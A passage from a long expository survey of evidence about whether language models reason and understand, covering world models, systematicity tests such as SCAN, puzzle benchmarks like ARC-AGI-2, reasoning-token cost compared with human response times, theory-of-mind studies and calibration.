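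His proposal is closer to current practice than it sounds, since a language model with programming tools can already write and run a simulation. On the extended claim, that would count as a success for text predictors. Tenenbaum objects that this makes language primary and rational models secondary, when the reverse is true in people.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, who also made the argument about accumulating errors, wants machines to learn their world models by watching. He objects to predicting every detail, not to prediction itself. Nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a system that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like these.

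His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, $f$, compresses what it sees into an abstract state, and another, $g$, predicts the state of a hidden part $y$ of a video from the visible part $x$. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert$$

Since $f$ is learned too, it can leave out whatever is unpredictable. It could also leave out everything, because if it gave every scene the same state, the error would be zero. Developers have to add safeguards against this.

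In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested a video version called V-JEPA in much the way psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of films, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and counted it as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible one. It was right about 98 percent of the time on one standard set of films, while language models that accept video and systems that predict pixels did little better than chance. V-JEPA had no built-in knowledge of objects, which is some evidence against the view that such knowledge must be innate.

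Later that year Meta published IntPhys 2, a harder set with more complicated scenes. People were almost always right, but most of the models tested scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. So the high score on the earlier films doesn't show a general grasp of physics.

The successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, it could predict the effects of a robot's movements. It plans by comparing possible movements and picking those whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using the system moved objects it had never seen. The article adds that such planning is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks, though LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the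 approach to abstract kinds of cause and effect.

### What watching can't settle

The robot recordings added something that ordinary video lacks, a record of what someone did and what happened next. Without such a record, a system can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Suppose a barometer's needle is low before most storms. A log of readings and storms fits the theory that low needles cause storms as well as it fits the true explanation, that falling air pressure causes both. The theories disagree only about what would happen if someone pushed the needle down by hand. With made-up numbers, and in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

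$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = 0.6 \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.1$$

The first is the chance of a storm when the needle happens to be low. The second is the chance of a storm when someone forces the needle down, which is the same as the ordinary chance of a storm. A longer log would make the estimate of the first more precise but would not provide the second.

A model trained on text is better placed to learn causes than one trained only on such a log, because people write down what they did. Recipes, laboratory reports and complaints about broken printers describe interventions and their results, and many texts state what causes what. Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that training also uncovers causes in a way that resembles an experiment. Training exposes the model to many passages that differ in some circumstances and agree in others, and the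 model learns which differences change what follows.

This can work only as far as the writers supplied the right comparisons, since the model has no control over what varies in the text. A difference in wording may also change the next word without reflecting any cause in the world, as when one formal phrase makes another more likely. Pietsch accepts that the structure in the text matches the world only if the training texts are suitable. If nobody has yet experimented on a new machine or disease, there may be no such text, and someone or something has to do the experiments.

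### The case for scale

Supporters of scaling can reply that most of the evidence against world models comes from small networks trained on only one kind of data. In Vafa's and Li's experiments, networks trained on larger and more varied datasets did learn more coherent models, and large language models are trained on far more varied data than any of these networks. Transformer's article says there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

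But more data of the same kind may not be enough, because the form of the data can also matter. When Liu and colleagues tried to improve the blurred map of space, adding data helped less and less, while cutting the number of tokens from 7,000 to 128 helped greatly.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested eight large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 on this consistency test, where a coherent model would score 1. All eight models are older than the first reasoning models, which may well do better. Researchers would have to repeat the consistency test to find out, because GPT-4 already had a perfect score on the puzzles.

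## Combining known parts and reasoning about new problems

People are usually more consistent than GPT-4 was on the seating puzzles. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog" without learning it separately. Cognitive scientists call this systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think or understand one combination of parts can also think or understand related combinations.

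### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from systematicity that neural networks are the wrong kind of theory of the mind. Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts consist of symbols, which keep their meaning when rules combine them in new ways.
3. A neural network either lacks this kind of structure or has it.
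4. If it lacks the structure, it can't explain systematicity. Someone could train it to handle both thoughts about the dog and the cat, but could just as easily train it to handle only one.
5. If it has the structure, it is merely one way of building a symbol system, as gears are one way of building a cash register.
6. So neural networks are not an alternative to symbols as a theory of thought.

The argument allows for an intelligent neural network, since one that implemented symbols could think as well as any other symbol system. It is therefore more relevant to the same-mechanism claim than to the text-only claim. But it also suggests that if nothing in a network's design makes it systematic, ordinary training should sometimes produce a network that handles one combination and fails on a closely related one.

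### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a small invented language of 20,910 commands, each of which stands for exactly one sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They trained recurrent networks to translate commands into actions, then tested the networks on commands they had never seen.

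| New commands in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which appeared only on its own in training | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which appeared only on its own in training | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had trained on "jump" about 10,000 times and had also trained on "walk twice" and "run twice", but they almost never got "jump twice" right. They did better with "turn left" because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left".

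The networks may have failed because nothing in their training showed that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump". With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3 percent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. Someone who had learned a rule for "twice" would hardly need 32 examples. Even the successes didn't look like rule-following, since one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

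*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), researchers instead tested whether the networks could combine familiar words into new commands such as "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks generalised considerably more on this test but still didn't learn compositionally.

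These were small networks trained only on SCAN, so we can't infer from the results what a large language model would do. The results do show that a network can score almost perfectly on new examples without having learned the rules that generated them.

### Practice on many small languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni solved the "jump" problem by changing the training (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). They trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks, each based on a miniature language with its own randomly generated rules. In each task, the network received example instructions with their meanings and had to interpret new instructions. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to work them out from the examples and combine them.

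The researchers then tested the network and 25 people on a language neither had seen. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it. "Kiki" swaps the order of whatever comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. People studied 14 examples and got 80.7 percent of the new instructions right, while the network got 82.4 percent. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent.

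The two overall scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people do. One such mistake was to translate each word into one circle, even when the word was an instruction such as "repeat three times". More impressively, the best version of the network got everything right when the researchers took its most probable answers. On SCAN, a network trained in a similar way failed on 0.22 percent of the "jump" commands, while the same type of transformer with ordinary training failed on 99.27 percent.

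These experiments refute the claim that a standard neural network can't be systematic unless its designers build in symbols, but they don't refute all of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a network's design permits systematicity without guaranteeing it, and here the systematicity came from training. The network might also have learned to implement symbols, which their argument allows. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice, but they don't claim that children practise on thousands of artificial languages.

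The network also failed on every SCAN command that needed longer action sequences than those in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the words and combinations are new.

Ordinary text might provide some of the same practice. Novels introduce characters and manuals define terms, and both then use the new words in many combinations, so a model that learns words quickly from context will predict the rest of the text better. After preliminary tests on GPT-4, Lake and Baroni were unsure whether training on ordinary text is enough. They propose alternating next-word prediction with exercises that keep introducing new words.

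### How many steps fit into one pass

Some problems require both the right combination of parts and many steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is, and then outputs a probability for each possible next token. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer.

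Suppose a model has to start with 3 and repeatedly square the number, keeping only the last three digits each time. The first four results are 9, 81, 561 (from 6,561) and 721 (from 314,721). If each layer could do one squaring, a model with 100 layers could do at most 100 in one pass. It could memorise the answers for numbers this small. But keeping the last three digits is the same as taking the remainder after dividing by 1,000. If we replace 1,000 with a suitably chosen number hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a general way to skip the intermediate squarings without knowing that number's prime factors. Cryptographers use this problem to make puzzles that take a predictable time to solve.

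Writing down the intermediate results removes the limit. The model computes 9 and writes it down. On the next pass, "9" is part of the input, so all the layers are available to compute 81. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of layer-by-layer calculations grows from $L$ to about

$$L \times (T + 1)$$

A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out about 100,000 steps instead of 100. The extra steps are possible because the model produces text one token at a time, which LeCun considers a weakness.

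In work published in 2023 and 2024, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with limited numerical precision, a transformer in a single pass can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can also solve. If the transformer can write out intermediate steps before answering, and the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Like the chain-rule argument for next-token prediction, these results concern what a network could do with the right weights, not whether training will find them.

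Some long problems need few sequential steps. A network can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Even so, *Think Fast* (2026) found that models answering without writing out any steps tended to be less accurate on problems where o3-mini used more reasoning tokens (a rank correlation of about −0.7). This fits the theory, although problems that take more tokens may also be harder for other reasons.

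Written steps also help when the difficulty is in weighing evidence rather than calculating. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a task that separates collecting evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning was the main difference between strong and weak models, and it greatly improved the models' conclusions.

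### Changing the problem and keeping the logic

Researchers change a problem's familiar details but keep its logic to test whether a model relies on a general method or on memory of similar problems. McCoy's team similarly moved from common ciphers to rare ones.

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on addition in base nine, where each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 36 and 47, you first add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 84, whereas in base ten it would be 83. GPT-4 was almost always right about two-digit sums in base ten but did much worse in base nine, even when it wrote out its steps. It had apparently learned a method that was partly tied to base ten.

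People who have only ever used base ten would probably make more mistakes in base nine too, at least at first. Human reasoning also depends on familiar content in other tasks. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and have to choose the two that would test a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Most choose wrongly, but they do better when the rule is realistic. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found the same advantage in several models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5. Even the people in that study who took longer did no better than chance with arbitrary rules. So if a model becomes less accurate when the content changes, that isn't enough to show that it doesn't reason, unless people tested in the same way do better.

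Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many analogy problems, including some with letter strings. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. If the new order begins x, k, m, b, t, and "x k m" changes to "x k b", then "k m b" should change to "k m t". People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse.

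Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble finding a letter's position in a shuffled alphabet, which is a different skill from seeing the analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to count positions, it did about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can solve analogies, but weaker evidence that it uses the same mechanism as people, who could handle the shuffled alphabet without writing a program.

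In a third group of tests, researchers altered school mathematics problems. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers, and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. For example, if Ravi picks 12 apples on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's apples are small, he still has 21. In problems like this, models often subtracted the irrelevant number. OpenAI's o1-preview also lost accuracy, but much less than most other models. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, published in late 2025, used logic problems that sometimes included an irrelevant premise. The models generally did well, especially the larger ones and those with more post-training, but their scores depended on how the researchers set up the task.

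### Apple's puzzles

Another Apple team, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

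The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added discs. Near that point their reasoning also became shorter, although they had not reached their output limit. Even when the prompt contained the algorithm, they failed at about the same number of discs. The Apple team took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

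Alex Lawsen and other critics raised three objections. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles require more moves than a model can write in one answer. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of passengers had no solution because the boat was too small, but the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked the models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves, they could write one.

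The first objection doesn't explain every failure. A solution for 10 discs takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, which is within the models' limits. But even rare mistakes make a list that long likely to fail if the solver never corrects them, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Few people would do better by hand, though the study didn't test any. So the failures on tall towers show that the models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure, but they don't show that the models failed to understand it.

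Another of Apple's results is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing that needed only 11. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few examples of these river crossings. The Tower of Hanoi also follows a simple repeating pattern, while a river crossing requires the solver to look ahead.

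### From 3 to over 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. For models from 2026, the clearest evidence about unfamiliar rules comes from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles that earlier reasoning models had largely mastered. Many of its puzzles require the solver to combine several rules, or to apply a rule differently depending on the context. In some, one part of the grid is a key to what the shapes in another part mean. The organisers included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

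In May 2025, o3 solved 3.0 percent of these puzzles. In 2026, the best models solved more than 90 percent, so o3's low score was not proof that language models can't combine rules.

The models can't simply have memorised the answers, because the organisers don't publish the puzzles they use for scoring. But developers can train on the public examples and on many similar puzzles. The organisers saw signs of this in 2025, when a Gemini model used ARC's standard code for the colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The improvement may therefore resemble the success of Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which could handle new rules of the type it had practised. That is still systematic generalisation, but it doesn't guarantee success on a new type of problem. The successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with unfamiliar games.

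ARC-AGI-2 scores also count only the final grid. On Beger and colleagues' simpler ConceptARC puzzles, o3 sometimes produced the right grid using an unintended rule, and such a shortcut can fail on other grids that use the same idea. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids per puzzle, which gives shortcuts more chances to fail, but they tested only open models. We therefore don't know how often the best commercial models of 2026 reach the right grid using an unintended rule.

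### New mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a different kind of test, because a model can't have been trained on their solutions. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another). ChatGPT supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians checked it. Language models have solved several other decades-old problems in recent months.

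These results show that the models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. They may be combining known methods in new ways, as mathematicians do to solve many problems. But a few published successes don't show how often the models fail, and mathematics is unusually favourable to them because others can check a proof.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil told Nautilus that such systems are no longer just language models, because developers connect them to programs that work with symbols and formal logic. If he is right, the results support the extended claim but not the text-only claim. He also reports that newer models did worse than older ones on his own test, which measures how well a system finds short descriptions of data and uses them to predict. He thinks developers optimise their models for tests designed around human intelligence, which would explain his result.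 But a model could do worse on his test and still reason better about most problems people care about.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their reasoning either.

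### Human time and model tokens

Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues looked for a similarity in how people and models reason, and not only in their answers. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* compares how long people take over a problem with how many tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. The study began with four areas of reasoning and had grown to seven kinds of task by the time it appeared in a journal in 2025. For each task, the researchers calculated the correlation

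$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C, \log RT)$$

where $C$ is the number of reasoning tokens for each problem and $RT$ is people's average response time.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how closely DeepSeek-R1's token counts tracked the time people took. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. Between tasks, the correlation was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most. The between-task correlation is less impressive than its size suggests, because it rests on only seven points and almost any measure of difficulty would put simple sums below ARC puzzles.

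The match within tasks is more informative, but it doesn't always appear. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, even after controlling for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items made of invented words and found no general match, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer.

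In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation doesn't show that the model needs its extra reasoning tokens. They varied how long gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned, and in one condition they removed the reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that the model writes more about hard problems because its training data paired hard problems with long solutions.

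Hu and Wang's results make it less likely that the match comes from imitating long solutions. They compared easier and harder sums, such as those with two and three numbers, or with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind, which also took people longer. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to copy the written reasoning of models that had learned by reinforcement learning. The average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If imitation produced the match, the copies should have kept more of it.

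Hu and Wang also found that the correlation stayed the same when they set a model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. This is weaker evidence, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on most tasks. Their results also don't answer Vankov's main point. If a model can solve a problem equally well without its written steps, the number of steps may reflect the problem's difficulty without being part of how the model solves it.

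In replies to their critics, de Varda and colleagues say the similarity is in rational behaviour, not in algorithms. Any system with limited resources has reason to spend more effort on harder problems, and two systems can do so by different methods. Marin Dujmović illustrates this with a bird and a car, which can behave alike without working alike. De Varda also points out that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so he thinks the real computation probably happens in internal states that aren't language.

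The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which researchers joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems into compound questions. Each compound question should take about as much reasoning as its two problems take in total when solved separately. None of the ten reasoning models tested followed this pattern, although most wrote more for harder problems given one at a time.

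## Understanding other minds and monitoring one's own

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict what they will do. What people do often depends on what they believe, even when they are wrong. Some patients with severe aphasia still have this ability, but a language model has to learn it mostly from text.

### The false-belief test

Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. When Sally comes back, she will look for the sandwich on the table, because she doesn't know that Anne moved it.

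If Sally had watched Anne move the sandwich, a child could correctly predict Sally's behaviour without considering her beliefs, just by knowing where the sandwich was. Only when Sally's belief is false does a child need to consider it to predict correctly. Testers also ask where the sandwich really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tests of this kind in 1983. Most three-year-olds answer that Sally will look under the couch. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) states that theory of mind develops between the ages of four and six. Some experiments that measured where babies look suggest that it begins earlier, but other laboratories have had trouble replicating them.

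### Small changes to the stories

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models new stories of this type. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language, since text often describes people with different beliefs.

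In the same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the stories so that Sam should no longer expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate".

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
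| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average, just as a machine that gets many small products right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised its answers. The argument is convincing only if the altered stories are easy for someone who has theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave 757 people alterations of this kind, and the people also failed on half of them. Both people and models may have stuck to a familiar script, or overlooked what a transparent container implies.

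Kosinski then made his test stricter by adding three controls to each false-belief story, in which the character's belief was true, and repeating all four stories with the contents and label swapped. To solve a task, a model had to answer two questions about each of the eight stories and get all 16 right. Random guessing between two answers would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the 40 tasks, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75 percent, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. In the popcorn story, GPT-4 correctly changed its answer when a cousin told Sam what was in the bag, almost the same alteration that GPT-3.5 had failed on. But Strachan and colleagues found that GPT models did poorly on Ullman's alterations, so success depended on the details of the story.

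Kosinski's results are weaker evidence for the text-only claim than for the extended claim. OpenAI had further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human feedback, and the older models that had learned only to predict text solved no tasks. Those older models were also smaller or less capable in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Irony, hints and new curtains

Strachan and colleagues compared a total of 1,907 people with three models on several tests. The people and the models all did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about lies and misunderstandings, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

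In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, which the test counted as wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could make the inference but usually didn't give it as a definite answer, perhaps because post-training had made it cautious.

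The open model LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original faux pas questions, for which the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. Further tests, which varied how likely the speaker was to know, showed that this advantage was illusory. The model seems to have been biased towards answering that people don't know things. Comparing scores on the original questions alone would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

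People struggle to follow longer chains of belief, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on chains with six levels. People may fail at six levels because they lose track of the sentence, while a model has access to the whole text in its context window.

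### Using what one knows about a belief

The questions in all these tests are more or less directly about a character's mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories that don't mention seeing, knowing or believing. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked the model whether Mary was aware of the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and, after telling it that she had paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 1,147 stories, where guessing would score 50.

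| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgment of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Random guessing would score about 50, so it can't explain scores as low as GPT-4o's 15.3. The models apparently judged Mary by what they had read about the mould rather than by what she could know. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and GPT-4o reasoned at length that her neighbour would keep away from the toolbox, although the neighbour hadn't seen the snake.

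When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for judgments rose from 24.9 to 84.1 percent, while GPT-4o's reached only 42.2 percent. Claude therefore had most of the knowledge it needed but did not use it without a reminder. This is partly a failure of performance, but a person who needed such a reminder every time would still judge other people poorly.

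*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes literal from functional theory of mind. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock, but doesn't respond with paper, has only the literal kind. In such simple games, models that did well at one kind often did badly at the other.

### The same answers or the same computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. Most of the positive evidence is about answers, while experiments like Ullman's are designed to test the computation.

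Hu and colleagues compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a red dot on its own forehead seems to recognise its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot's passing wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. If a model has read hundreds of versions of the Sally-Anne test, its passing can be equally uninformative. Companies may also train new models on published test questions, which improves the models' scores without necessarily changing how they work out the answers.

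The claim that language models use the same mechanism as people is especially hard to test here because psychologists don't agree on the human mechanism. People might use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions to infer someone's state of mind from what they do. They might instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or have learned which outward signs go with which states of mind. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends ruling out simpler explanations one at a time, as researchers do with animals.

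In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of two models with about 7 billion weights each. The probes could separately detect what a character believed and what was true, and altering these internal states changed the models' answers. So at least some models represent another person's belief as distinct from the facts. This rules out the crudest shortcuts but doesn't show that people do it in the same way.

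### Newer models and live interaction

GPT-5 has largely mastered the classic false-belief test. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it gave a probability of about 100 percent that a character would look for an object where she had left it. Adults in a 2007 study by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom were less certain, and could be swayed by their own knowledge of where the object really was, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias. It can therefore do what people do on this test, but the missing bias is a small piece of evidence that it uses a different mechanism.

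Creating a belief in someone is harder than answering questions about what they believe. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a simulated building and told them which beliefs to create in its occupants. To make Liam believe wrongly that a clock is in the kitchen, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move the clock. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people, though its success varied more than theirs did between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The people had already passed two simple versions of the task, which makes GPT-5's result more impressive.

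In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one player might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "saucepan", "spade", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herb" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, they should ignore their jobs and choose "time".

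Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's job, it had difficulty unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models made the expected choice only 20 to 30 percent of the time, often because the better-informed player failed to account for what its partner didn't know. Those models were mostly small, however. Rocca and colleagues also report no human scores, and people might not all choose "time" either.

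Reasoning models aren't consistently better than ordinary models at understanding other minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared the two kinds of model within the same series and found that the reasoning models scored higher on one set of theory-of-mind questions and lower on another, with mixed results on a third. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code gives a model little practice in working out what others know.

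Better scores on stories also don't guarantee better conversations. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts and further training that had raised the story scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. These methods did not reliably improve how the models helped simulated users with mathematics, code or editing. They raised GPT-4o's ratings in simulated counselling, but when 100 people talked to versions of the models about problems such as a job crisis, the gains were often too small for them to notice.

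Social success may not require much theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people did better than o3 at a tightly controlled persuasion task that required finding out what the target knew and wanted. In more realistic experiments with human targets, o3 persuaded at least as well as people did, while appealing less to the targets' states of mind than it had in the controlled task. A model's ability to persuade people is therefore poor evidence that it understands them.

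### Knowing what one doesn't know

Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and some definitions of general intelligence treat it as a separate faculty. A student uses it when she realizes she doesn't know a chapter well enough yet and keeps revising. Researchers often measure it by asking for an answer and a level of confidence in it.

Someone is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

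$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A person is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers she gives with 80 percent confidence are right. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as when it gets 70 of 100 questions right and attaches a confidence of 70 percent to every answer. A second measure is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This is 0.5 for the model in the example and 1 for a model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

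People are often overconfident. In experiments from the 1970s, people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they were right were wrong more than one time in ten. Pretraining should favour good calibration, since it rewards probabilities that match the actual frequencies. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training made the match considerably worse. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in the same year that the confidence several post-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than their output probabilities were, so some of the lost information was still available.

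### Why a good predictor makes things up

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model that predicts text well has to produce some false statements. Their clearest examples are facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

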